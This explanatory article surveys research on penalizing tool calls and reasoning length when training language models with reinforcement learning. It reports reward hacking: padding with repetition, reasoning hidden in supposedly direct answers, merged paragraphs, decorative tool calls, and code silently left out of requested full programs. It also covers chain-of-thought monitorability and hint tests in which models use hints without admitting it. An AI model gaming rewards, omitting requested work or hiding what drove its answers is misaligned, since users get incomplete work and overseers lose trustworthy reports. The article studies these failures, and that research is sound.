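The main experiments compared OTC with Search-R1, a method that trains a model to search without charging for it. Search-R1 used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO. For a base model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy and average calls on three sets of questions were:

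| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, no charge | 44.9%, 3.28 | 38.0%, 3.74 | 37.5%, 3.64 |
| OTC with PPO | 44.6%, 1.04 | 38.3%, 1.46 | 39.1%, 1.83 |
| OTC with GRPO | 44.4%, 0.99 | 36.6%, 1.01 | 25.0%, 0.78 |

With PPO, the charge removed half or more of the calls with almost no loss of accuracy. The model also beat Search-R1 on all five question sets from outside its training data. But the prompt may have contributed to these results, because Wang and colleagues also told the model to "make every search call count". The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, did worse with PPO, and its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 40.3% to 35.5%.

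### A productivity score that rises as accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues propose judging such models by "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. On Bamboogle, OTC with GRPO raised productivity from 0.10 to 0.32, but only because tool calls fell faster than correct answers, which dropped from 24 to 16 out of 64. In a preliminary experiment with a code tool, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 26.7% to 20.0% while productivity rose to two and a half times its earlier level.

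The ratio can grow without limit as the number of calls approaches zero. A model that answers one question in a hundred correctly and makes one search per two hundred questions has a productivity of 2, about four times the best score that Wang and colleagues report for search on Natural Questions. Optimising this measure directly would be a clear case of Goodhart's law.

A more useful figure is the accuracy gained per extra call. On Bamboogle, the uncharged model made 2.86 more calls per question and scored 12.5 points higher, a gain of 0.044 correct answers per extra call. The gain was 0.048 on the AIME, 0.005 on HotpotQA and 0.002 on Natural Questions. A developer can compare these gains with the real price of a call. If a call costs as much as 0.01 correct answers are worth, OTC's GRPO version is the better model for HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and the uncharged model is better for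 Bamboogle and the AIME, though those last two results are noisy because they come from only 64 and 30 questions.

### Charging more on easy questions

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform charge for tool calls suppresses useful exploration on hard questions, and that a strong one early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether. A uniform charge does little harm to a skilled model, which keeps any call that makes a large difference. The objection is stronger while the model is learning, because its calls on hard questions still add little. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar pattern without any training. It found that when prompts ask models to use tools sparingly, each avoided call tends to reduce accuracy more on hard tasks.

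Chen and colleagues named their method EAPO, for Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization. It samples 16 responses to each question and forbids tools in at least two of them, which shows whether the model can manage alone. It then multiplies the task reward by:

d + (1 − d) × exp(−β(k − k_min))

Here *d* is the share of responses that are wrong, *k* is the number of calls in the response, and k_min is the fewest calls in any correct response. The strength of the charge, β, was 1 in the main experiments.

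If at least one response is correct without tools, a correct answer with one call keeps 45% of its reward when 14 of the 16 responses are correct, and 92% when only 2 are. If every correct response used at least one call, the charge applies only to calls after the first.

This adjustment isn't enough to free the beginner model from the learning trap. About two thirds of its responses are wrong, so a correct answer with one search keeps about 79% of its reward. Searching then earns 0.28, still less than the 0.30 for answering directly, though it would come out slightly ahead with β at 0.5. EAPO also reduces the danger by first training the model to imitate 10,000 examples of tool use. When Chen and colleagues left out that stage, the score on HotpotQA fell from 54.1 to 32.7. The number of calls hardly changed, so the model hadn't learned to avoid tools, but it hadn't learned to use them well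 either.

They tested EAPO on five sets of mathematics problems and four of knowledge questions. The table gives average scores and calls, with accuracy for mathematics and F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, for knowledge:

| Model and training | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO without a charge | 51.7, 1.13 calls | 36.3, 2.54 calls |
| Qwen2.5-3B, EAPO | 55.0, 0.97 calls | 42.9, 2.01 calls |
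| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO without a charge | 60.2, 0.96 calls | 46.8, 2.87 calls |
| Qwen2.5-7B, EAPO | 63.5, 0.99 calls | 51.6, 2.08 calls |

Chen and colleagues report gains of 7% to 10% over GRPO across the nine benchmarks, with 18% to 25% fewer tool calls. The gains are relative, so the 7% gain for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model amounts to about 4 points. The reduction in that model's tool calls came entirely from the knowledge questions.

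The charge itself seems to have helped. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model made 3.49 calls per question on HotpotQA instead of 1.99 and scored 2.9 points lower. Extra searches can do harm by filling the context with irrelevant text. But Chen and colleagues did not use OTC as a baseline, so they did not test whether a charge that depends on difficulty works better than a uniform one.

The charge also failed to remove some clearly unnecessary tool calls. On the easy GSM8K problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.2% without tools before training. After EAPO it scored 92.0% and still made 1.01 calls per problem, even though a tool-free answer to such an easy problem earned more than twice as much reward in training as one that used a call. This may be because EAPO gets its tool-free responses partly by changing the prompt. The model may have learned to answer directly only when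 the prompt forbids tools.

### When calls disappear

Ye and colleagues found that penalizing tool calls can make a model stop using tools almost entirely. They retrained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with their own implementation of OTC. Calls by the 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.01 per response after step 300, but the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models kept using tools.

This matches the second half of the learning trap, in which a model that has stopped calling tools can't learn that they help. The first half fits less well, since the 27-billion-parameter model could use tools competently before training. Its greater knowledge may have made it vulnerable, because a model that can answer more training questions from memory will set OTC's *n* to zero more often, which makes every search on those questions look wasteful. Ye and colleagues blame efficiency rewards that compare a model with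 its own recent responses, because the standard gets stricter as the model makes fewer calls.

Models can abandon tools even without a charge, so the charge may not have caused the collapse. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first saw up to 64 frames spread across the video, and could then call a tool to look more closely at particular stretches. Supervised training had taught it to use the tool often. In an early GRPO run that rewarded only accuracy and correct formatting, calls fell from 2.5 per response to zero by step 7.

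Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the overview frames, which were often enough to answer the question, leaving the model little reason to make a call even without a charge. Calls were also risky because the model often got the required format wrong when it sampled responses during training. An older model in the same setup kept its formatting nearly perfect but made no calls in 520 steps.

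To make the tool useful again, they randomly varied the number of overview frames between 4 and 64, so that some questions required a closer look. With that change alone, the model averaged 1.36 calls per response during training, compared with 0.02 under ordinary GRPO. But its accuracy was lower on four of the six test sets.

To find out whether a charge caused tool avoidance, a developer therefore needs a second run with the same model, data and tools but no charge. Ye and colleagues did not include such a run in their comparison. Their own method also charges for calls, yet the 27-billion-parameter model trained with it kept using tools, so a charge alone doesn't always make tool use collapse.

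Call counts from training can also understate how often a model uses tools in testing. The finished ParaVT model averaged 0.21 calls per response in training, but used the tool on at least 99.6% of the questions in every video benchmark for which Yang and colleagues report tool use. In testing, the model always picked the most probable next token, whereas in training it sampled tokens at random, which made malformed calls more common.

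Fewer tool calls can even be a sign of skill. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reasoned at length before acting performed better overall than models that called tools quickly and often. The models that reasoned at length made fewer calls, and over 70% of those calls succeeded.

### Calls that contribute nothing

A model can also make the opposite error and call tools without using what they return. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls this "tool-call hacking" and studies it in research agents that answer questions from several sources, such as web search and a knowledge graph. The usual reward covers the format of the calls and the correctness of the final answer, so an agent can earn the full reward by searching, ignoring the results and answering correctly from memory. Ma and colleagues saw this in agents that used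 only a few of their tools, and in reasoning that didn't depend on the retrieved text.

The proposed remedy requires the model to state after each call whether the results were helpful and, if so, to cite them. During training, a program sometimes replaces the cited documents with unrelated text and measures how far the model's confidence in "helpful" falls. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the model gets a reward of 0.6, but it gets nothing if its confidence doesn't change, because its judgement evidently didn't depend on the documents. The model also gets rewards for valid citations, cited text that supports the answer, and correctness.

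On HotpotQA, a judge model marked 67.2% of the resulting agent's answers correct, compared with 61.7% for an agent with the same tools and the usual reward. On a second set of multi-step questions, the figures were 78.0% and 67.4%.

A charge per call would also discourage decorative calls, since they don't raise the chance of success. The Proof-of-Use reward has no such charge and favours calling tools. A researched answer can earn almost a full point, but a correct answer without any call can earn at most a third of a point, because it scores nothing for citations or the sensitivity test. This makes sense if users need answers they can trace to a source, but it would teach the model to search needlessly for a question like 1 + 1.

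A developer who counts only calls and correct answers can't tell whether the answers are based on evidence. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question was whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. The model trained without a charge searched three times, OTC with PPO combined both names in one search, and OTC with GRPO answered from memory. All three were right. The answer from memory incurred no tool charge, but nothing in the response could help a user check it.

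### Why a call is a poor unit

The number of calls measures cost accurately only if every call costs about the same. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests models on trip planning with tools whose costs vary. Each single-step tool has a random cost between 15 and 25. The models can also use bundled tools that do the work of several single ones. A bundle costs the sum of its parts plus or minus a random amount, so it may be cheaper or more expensive than separate calls.

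Suppose three single tools cost 16, 17 and 18, and a bundle that replaces them costs 58. The separate calls are the better choice because they cost 51 in total. But a charge per call counts them as three calls and the bundle as one, so it would train a model to choose the bundle, which costs 7 more. The count is wrong here in the sense used in the first section, and changing the charge per call can't correct it.

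Replacing the count with actual costs works only if the model can compare them. In *CostBench*, Liu and colleagues gave each model the price of every tool. On tasks that took five steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached the right result in 88% of cases but followed the cheapest path in only 18%. GPT-5 followed the cheapest path in 96%, but that rate fell below 75% on the hardest tasks, and to about 35% when prices changed partway through. Newer models may well do better, and the study did not test whether training with a charge would improve the results.

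Even identical calls can differ in cost, depending on how the model arranges them. Yang and colleagues estimate the input that a model processes when it makes K calls, starting from a prompt of P tokens and receiving C tokens from each call:

one call per turn: (K + 1)P + K(K + 1)C/2

all calls in one turn: 2P + KC

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens and a model makes four calls that each return 1,000. The model processes a total of 60,000 tokens if it makes the calls one at a time, and 24,000 if it makes them together. Reusing stored computation would narrow the gap. In tests, making calls together cut the average wait from 80 seconds to 49 and slightly improved accuracy. A charge per call would be the same either way, because the number of calls is the same.

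A developer can measure resource use more closely by including fees, processed tokens and waiting time in the penalty, which also makes it harder to shift that use elsewhere. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) warns that controlling tool calls too tightly may only move resource use to planning, routing or verification. The OTC model that answered the opera question from memory replaced a search with more of its own reasoning, which took little compute in that case but might not in others.

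### Pricing missing evidence

Ye and colleagues try to keep accuracy and efficiency apart in their reward. For a correct answer, it is:

reward = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))

u = calls / budget + share of evidence not found

The budget is an estimate of how many calls the question needs. Another model makes it before training by cutting a known successful solution down to its essential steps, and lists the evidence that each step should find. The budget then stays fixed, so the standard doesn't tighten as the model makes fewer calls. Repeated calls count twice. The function tanh keeps the reward for a correct answer between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ sets how sharply it responds to cost. With a budget of four calls and γ = 1, correct answers earn:

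| Correct response | u | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls, all the evidence | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Four calls, all the evidence | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| No calls, no evidence | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Eight calls, all the evidence | 2.0 | 0.62 |

A lucky guess therefore earns no more reward than a properly researched answer within the budget, whereas under OTC the guess can earn more. A wrong answer gets partial credit for evidence found, but always less than any correct answer.

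The method also adds the known successful solution to each group of responses during training, so every group contains at least one response that used tools and succeeded. This tackles the sampling problem in the learning trap. When most of the model's own attempts fail, the added response pulls the model back towards using tools. EAPO's forced responses instead show the model what happens without tools.

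Ye and colleagues trained each model to respond to a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt, with a higher price per call under "low". Success rates and average calls on GAIA were:

| Model | Untrained | OTC | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
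| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

The OTC figures for the largest model come from a version saved before the model collapsed. For the 9-billion-parameter model under "low", more than half of the saving came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls. Almost all of those attempts had failed, so cutting them short removes many calls but hardly any correct answers.

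It's less clear that the charge for missing evidence protects tool use. When Ye and colleagues removed it, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded just as often and its calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00. If the charge had been keeping the model from avoiding tools, calls should have fallen. But the partial credit for evidence remained in place and may have prevented avoidance instead.

The reward scores accuracy and efficiency separately but multiplies the scores before GRPO compares the responses, so the advantage still mixes the two goals. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation still magnifies small differences in efficiency, as it does with length penalties. Computing separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency would separate the goals more fully, and the developer could then limit the efficiency advantage without weakening the one for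 accuracy.

The losses appeared on questions that needed only a few calls. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where most questions take two steps, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% under "low" and to 70.4% under "high". Even on GAIA, where its success rate under "low" barely changed, 21% of the calls that training had removed were necessary, according to the judge model.

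## Shortcuts, omitted work and other cheap ways to lower the count

A model trained with a penalty on length or tool use can increase its reward without becoming more efficient. It may lower the measured count while using as many resources as before, or it may use fewer resources by leaving out part of the task. A developer can catch the first problem by measuring total resource use, which won't have fallen. Omitted work does reduce total resource use, so the developer has to inspect the work to detect it.

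### Padding hard problems with repetition

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The model's responses grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell. The researchers wanted a reward that favoured short correct answers but encouraged the model to think for longer when it was likely to fail.

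Their "cosine reward" moves smoothly between two values as the response gets longer:

reward = r_L + (r₀ − r_L) × (1 + cos(πℓ/L)) / 2

Here ℓ is the response length, L is the maximum length, and r₀ and r_L are the rewards at lengths zero and L. (The paper's formula swaps the two end values, but its description makes the intended direction clear.) In the main experiments, the reward for a correct answer fell from 2 to 1 as length increased, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A response that hit the limit scored −10.

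| Length as a share of the maximum | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |

A model that pads a response from 25% to 75% of the maximum length, with text that doesn't affect its chance of being right, loses 0.71 points if the answer is correct and gains 7.07 if it is wrong. Padding therefore increases the expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 10/11, or about 91%. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about half of the MATH-500 problems before this training, so padding would have increased its expected reward on many of them.

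Yeo and colleagues found that, with enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The pressure to write more was strongest when accuracy in training was low, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

Researchers reduced repetition by subtracting 0.05 from the reward at each token of any 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response. They used PPO, which can reward or penalize individual tokens, and made the penalty weaker for tokens further back. With a discount factor of 0.99, a token 100 places before the repetition gets 37% of the penalty, and one 500 places before it gets less than 1%. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 57.8% with this factor and 55.7% when the penalty applied equally to all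 earlier tokens. The penalty shortened responses and improved test scores, but it catches only exact repetition, so a model could still pad its response by making the same point in different words.

The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a much smaller run, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and rewarded it only for getting close to 20 characters. The model filled its 256-token limit with random numbers. The post gives the resulting length as 256, so each token apparently added one character, whereas 256 tokens of ordinary English would contain about 1,000 characters. The model had reduced its character count without writing fewer tokens. Since every response was then the same length, the advantages were zero and learning stopped far from the 20-character target.

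### Reasoning moved into the answer

Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write their reasoning in a separate section before the answer, and a non-thinking mode, in which they leave that section empty and answer directly. Developers can train such a model to choose between the modes by giving a larger reward for correct direct answers, which in effect penalizes use of the thinking section.

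Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, studied a reward of this kind:

| Mode | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking | 2 | −1 |

The training program counts a response as non-thinking if its first token is the marker that closes the thinking section, whatever comes next. A model can therefore close the section immediately and do its reasoning in the answer. If this works as well as ordinary thinking and both succeed with probability *p*, the expected reward is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, compared with *p* in thinking mode. Reasoning in the answer therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above 50%.

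Gan and colleagues found this behaviour in AutoThink, an earlier method with a similar reward. After the first stage of training, the model's supposedly direct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its responses in thinking mode. They then trained a model with the reward in the table and measured how often its direct answers contained words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The figure was 3.9% after 100 steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500, so a developer who checked only the early stage would have seen almost no problem.

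Gan and colleagues' remedy is to limit the length of direct answers separately for each question. The training program averages the number of tokens that thinking-mode responses to the question contain after the thinking section, where the model normally just presents its solution. A direct answer may be up to twice that long. If the average is 500 tokens, a direct answer of 1,001 tokens scores −2 even if it is correct. They argue that a uniform limit works less well because the full reasoning for an easy question can be shorter than the plain solution to a hard one.

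With the limit, thinking words appeared in 0%, 7.2% and 5.1% of direct answers at the same three steps, and direct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 995 tokens. But the limit accounts for little of the overall saving on that benchmark, because the model answered directly only 1.7% of the time. Tokens per response fell from 16,865 to 8,537, mainly because responses in thinking mode also became about half as long. The reward didn't penalize their length, so the 16,000-token limit during training probably shortened them.

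Reasoning can move into the answer even without a bonus for direct answers. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with the thinking section always empty and a reward only for correctness. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per response. The two smaller models changed in the same direction.

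Most of the gain seems to have come from the model's existing thinking mode, which it had started using in the answer, rather than from new methods that needed more space. To test this, Zhu and colleagues identified a small part of the original model's internal activity that differed between the two modes. While the trained model was answering, they replaced that part with the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, which removed 75% of the gain from training. Replacing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. When they instead tripled the trained model's weight changes, 51% of its responses contained the marker that closes a thinking section, even though none was open.

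A model rewarded for correct answers has enough incentive to reason wherever it can, and a length penalty on only the thinking section encourages it to reason in the final answer instead. Lee and colleagues' penalty spares explanations in the final answer, but it doesn't discourage the model from moving its reasoning there. Penalizing the length of both sections removes the incentive to move reasoning, but it also penalizes explanations. Gan and colleagues' limit is a compromise because it leaves room for an ordinary solution but not for a long search.

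A model may also move its reasoning into the final answer when a developer limits thinking only after training. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), a report on one of the chip company's reasoning models, cutting off the thinking section at a fixed budget led the model to use more tokens in the final answer. The effect disappeared after the developers added examples with truncated reasoning to supervised training. A developer who sets a thinking budget should therefore measure the length of the whole response.

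### Charging for words and paragraphs

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a penalty on reflection words that was introduced in response to the same problem. During an early run, the non-thinking version of the model began to reason in its answers, although its developers had promised users brief ones. They then reduced the reward for correct answers in three steps as the number of words such as "wait" and "hmm" increased.

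The developers' word counts imply an average response of about 2,900 characters with the penalty and about 9,700 without it. A change of vocabulary alone would not explain this difference, so the model seems to have written much less.

A penalty per paragraph is easier to get around than a penalty per token. In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted to penalize unnecessary reasoning steps instead of tokens, so they counted each paragraph as one step. A correct response loses 0.01 for every paragraph beyond the number in the shortest correct response to the same problem. If the shortest has 12 paragraphs, a response with 20 loses 0.08. The model can avoid that loss by deleting eight paragraphs, or by removing eight paragraph breaks and keeping all the text.

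During training, the model first dropped redundant steps and its responses became shorter. Later, it began merging several steps into one paragraph, much as a penalty per tool call favours one bundled call over several separate ones. Wu and colleagues ended training when the average response stopped getting shorter. By then, their 7-billion-parameter model used about a third as many tokens on MATH500 as it had originally, with the same accuracy.

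The stopping rule works because the reward depends on the number of paragraphs and not the number of tokens. When the model starts to exploit the reward by merging paragraphs, the paragraph count falls but the token count doesn't. Other developers could compare the rewarded count with any measure of resource use that isn't part of the reward, such as running time.

### Skipped words and missing code

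A study posted on LessWrong in August 2026 looked for cases where a model saves tokens by doing less. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps with Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty at a weight of 0.4. They used about 2,400 mathematics problems with eight responses per problem, and the penalty covered both the chain of thought and the answer. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, although they sampled only one response per problem at each checkpoint. They then tested the model on tasks unrelated to mathematics.

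In one task, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one, "independant". Before training, the model recited the text word by word and gave the right count in 94% of attempts. After training with the penalty, it was right in 84%. In half of the failures, it went through the text a paragraph at a time and concluded that there were no mistakes. It chose this approach at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as the wording of individual steps.

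The drop is only suggestive. Each percentage comes from about 100 attempts, and the researchers put the difference at about 2.3 standard deviations. They used only one text with one mistake. They also compared the trained model only with the original, not with a model trained on the same problems without a penalty, so the mathematics training itself may have caused part of the drop.

When the researchers asked the model to work step by step, it went back to checking each word. The training had changed its default method but had not removed its ability to check carefully. A user who knows about the fault can easily correct it, but someone who receives a confident count of zero has no obvious reason to ask again.

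The result also makes it harder to choose the size of a penalty. No proofreading task appeared in training, so the developer never decided how much a missed spelling mistake should count. The model carried over a habit from mathematics problems, where a quicker method may have been almost as accurate. A penalty that suits the training problems can therefore be too high for other work.

The researchers found a different kind of omission in programming. They gave the model the code for a class (a group of related functions, called methods) and asked it to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used the method, and return the complete program. They ran each task 50 times on each of three models: the original, one trained for 100 steps without a penalty, and one trained for 100 steps with a penalty weight of 0.4 and then 60 more at 0.6.

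On two of the tasks, the penalized model's success rate dropped sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then often stopped before the remaining methods, none of which needed changes. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later method did need editing, performance fully recovered. The model had apparently been leaving out code it only had to copy.

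The researchers call this a nuanced form of laziness, since the model made all the essential changes. That description is fair if a person merges the changes by hand. But the user had asked for the full program, and a coding agent that replaced the old file with the model's output would delete working methods. The omission was also hard to predict from the chain of thought, where a second language model found no sign that the first was planning to leave anything out.

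Whether a model should leave out unchanged code depends on the setting. Copying 2,000 tokens of code adds as much to the token count as writing 2,000 new ones, and many programmers would prefer to see only the changes. A developer can safely save those tokens by asking for a list of edits and giving the model a tool that applies them. Without such a tool, omitting the unchanged lines leaves the work incomplete.

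### Terse refusals and ordinary conversations

The LessWrong researchers also gave three models about 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception. They used a language model to sort the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusals with an explanation, and terse refusals. They expected the two shorter kinds, full compliance and terse refusal, to become more common.

Only terse refusals became more common in all three models. Compared with training without a penalty, their share rose by about 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and 3 in an NVIDIA model with 8 billion. The researchers estimated these changes at between 2.4 and 7 standard deviations. Refusals with an explanation became less common, while compliance with harmful requests changed little and in no consistent direction.

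The missing explanation matters little to someone trying to commit fraud, but a person with a legitimate purpose, such as a bank employee writing a training exercise about scams, could have used it to rephrase the request. Theory predicts this kind of loss for a quality the reward doesn't measure. But the mathematics training didn't include refusals, so the penalty can't have acted on them directly. The models must have generalised from shorter solutions to shorter replies.

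The penalty made almost no difference in ordinary conversations. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with and without it, then compared the two models' answers to 100 single-message requests from WildBench, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model judged only the answers, checking for four faults: confident falsehoods, confused or contradictory writing, an inappropriate tone, and too much or too little information.

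This comparison used 100 requests, so it could have missed moderate changes. If one model showed a fault in 10% of its answers, the other's rate would have to differ by about 8 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The result makes a general decline in quality unlikely, but it doesn't rule out rarer losses like the missing methods, which appeared only when the model had a lot of text to copy.

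The researchers concluded that the penalty had no critically bad side effects, based partly on separate tests of whether the models admitted to using hints. Their results mostly support this for small models that still have room to reason. The strongest compression cut output to about 15% of its original length, and they couldn't shorten it much further without harming the model's abilities. They suggested that behaviour might change more at shorter lengths.

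### Explanations that shrink without a charge

A model can also leave out work when its training doesn't penalize length. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts broke the company's rules. The models had to reason through the relevant policy before giving a verdict. When the reward depended on whether the verdict was correct, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some responses gave almost no explanation before the verdict.

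The models earned no extra reward for explanations that didn't improve the verdict, and training didn't penalise them for moving away from the original model's style. Liu and colleagues also mention a length bias in GRPO, which they tried to reduce by changing how training normalised the rewards. Whatever the exact cause, the shrinkage was as large as in many runs with explicit length penalties. A developer who had added a small length penalty to this run could easily have blamed the penalty for all of the shrinkage.

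The shorter explanations also distorted the count of factual errors. An automatic judge found fewer errors as training continued, but Liu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the explanations containing fewer statements. If one statement in 20 is false, an explanation with 20 statements contains one error on average and an explanation with four contains 0.2, although both are equally reliable per statement. A developer who compares models before and after efficiency training should therefore count errors per statement and check separately whether the explanations still cover the important points.

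Liu and colleagues tried two additions to the reward. One favoured reasoning within a target range of lengths. The other used a rubric, a list of specific checks on the reasoning, such as whether it had compared two profile pictures correctly. The table gives F1, a score that combines how many violations a model catches with how many of its accusations are right:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
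|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| With a length target | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With a length target and a rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The length target helped one model and not the other, perhaps because a model can reach a target with empty text, as Yeo and colleagues' model did. Adding the rubric improved both, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The rubric rewards particular pieces of work, so padding doesn't satisfy it as easily. It also takes more resources, because another language model or a person has to assess the reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that the capacity of the judging model limited how many responses they could sample for each prompt.

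## Whether shorter reasoning still shows what drove the answer

Developers read chains of thought to find out how a model reached its answer and whether it did anything wrong. A length penalty doesn't reward the model for including this information, so training may remove the sentence that shows why the model chose its answer.

### The concern about monitoring

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another language model, to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model will cheat on a test. Monitorability depends on both models. If the model's reasoning is accurate but in French, a monitor that can't read French can't use it.

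When training rewards only the final answer, a model has no incentive to leave out or disguise information in its reasoning. Guan and colleagues argue that a length penalty creates one. Ordinary language could be more compact, so the reasoning might drift towards a denser language that people can't follow. The model might also drop whatever it doesn't need to reach its answer. In one of their examples, a model facing an impossible coding task considers a trick that would fool the tests, and writes that this is "arguably cheating". That remark is very useful to a monitor, but the model doesn't need it to pass the tests. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), lists limits on thinking time or tokens among the reasons training could make models harder to monitor.

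Some of the paper's measurements fit this concern. Across 13 evaluations, models with longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that were given only actions and answers. In two large training runs, for OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, with a noticeable dip in the middle of the Codex run. These changes largely followed the length of the reasoning.

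But by Goodhart's law, this correlation may not hold once training rewards brevity. The evidence for it comes mostly from comparing models at different effort settings, without training them to be brief. Training with a length penalty may lead a model to cut different sentences from the ones it leaves out at low effort.

### The hint test

A common test of faithfulness checks whether the reasoning mentions something that changed the answer:

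1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is D."
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches from another answer to D.
4. Count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint in those cases.

Anthropic used this test in 2025 with several kinds of hint. Some were neutral, like the professor's opinion, while others told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one.

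Arora and Zanette ran a version of the test on their 7-billion-parameter models, using 5,000 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. A program counted a response as faithful if it contained a term such as "Stanford" or "Professor".

| Model | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 0.622 |
| Penalty weight 0.05 | 0.583 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 0.480 |
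| Penalty weight 0.2 | 0.518 |
| Penalty weight 0.4 | 0.515 |
| Ordinary model without long reasoning | 0.301 |

Arora and Zanette conclude that more compression generally makes a model less faithful, but that the compressed models remain much more faithful than the ordinary one. Among the compressed models, however, the one with a weight of 0.1 scored lowest, even though it wrote much longer solutions than the one with a weight of 0.4. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same problems with a weight of zero, so the mathematics training itself may have caused some of the drop.

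The test also counts switches that happen by chance, which matters for efficiency training. A model that samples its answers at random will sometimes switch to D without being influenced by the hint, so its reasoning has no influence to report. Suppose the hint causes 90 switches, the model mentions it in 60 of them, and chance causes another 10. The score is 60 out of 100, or 0.60. If training makes the model's answers more erratic, so that chance causes 30 switches, the score falls to 60 out of 120, or 0.50, even though the model mentions the hint just as often when it causes a switch.

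### How the definition reverses the result

The researchers whose LessWrong post reported the skipped words and missing code also ran the hint test and found that faithfulness rose with compression. They had a language model judge each response and counted it as faithful only if the reasoning included a statement that the answer depended on the hint.

Suppose that a model switches to D after writing, "The Stanford professor says D, but I should work this out for myself." The sentence contains the word "Stanford", so Arora and Zanette's program counts it as faithful. The LessWrong judge counts it as unfaithful, because the model denies relying on the hint and then gives the hinted answer anyway. The definitions can also disagree the other way:

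| Reasoning before the model answers D | Mentions the hint | Says the answer depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| "The Stanford professor says D, but I should work this out for myself." | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| "I can't decide, so I'll trust the Stanford professor." | Faithful | Faithful |
| "The expert quoted above is probably right." | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| "Options A to C contradict the definition." | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

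The disagreement remains even when the models are the same. The LessWrong researchers scored Arora and Zanette's trained models with the stricter definition, and faithfulness rose with the penalty weight for every type of hint. When they counted mentions instead, they reproduced the published scores within the margin of error for all but one model. They got that match only after trying different positions for the hint in the prompt, which changed the scores considerably.

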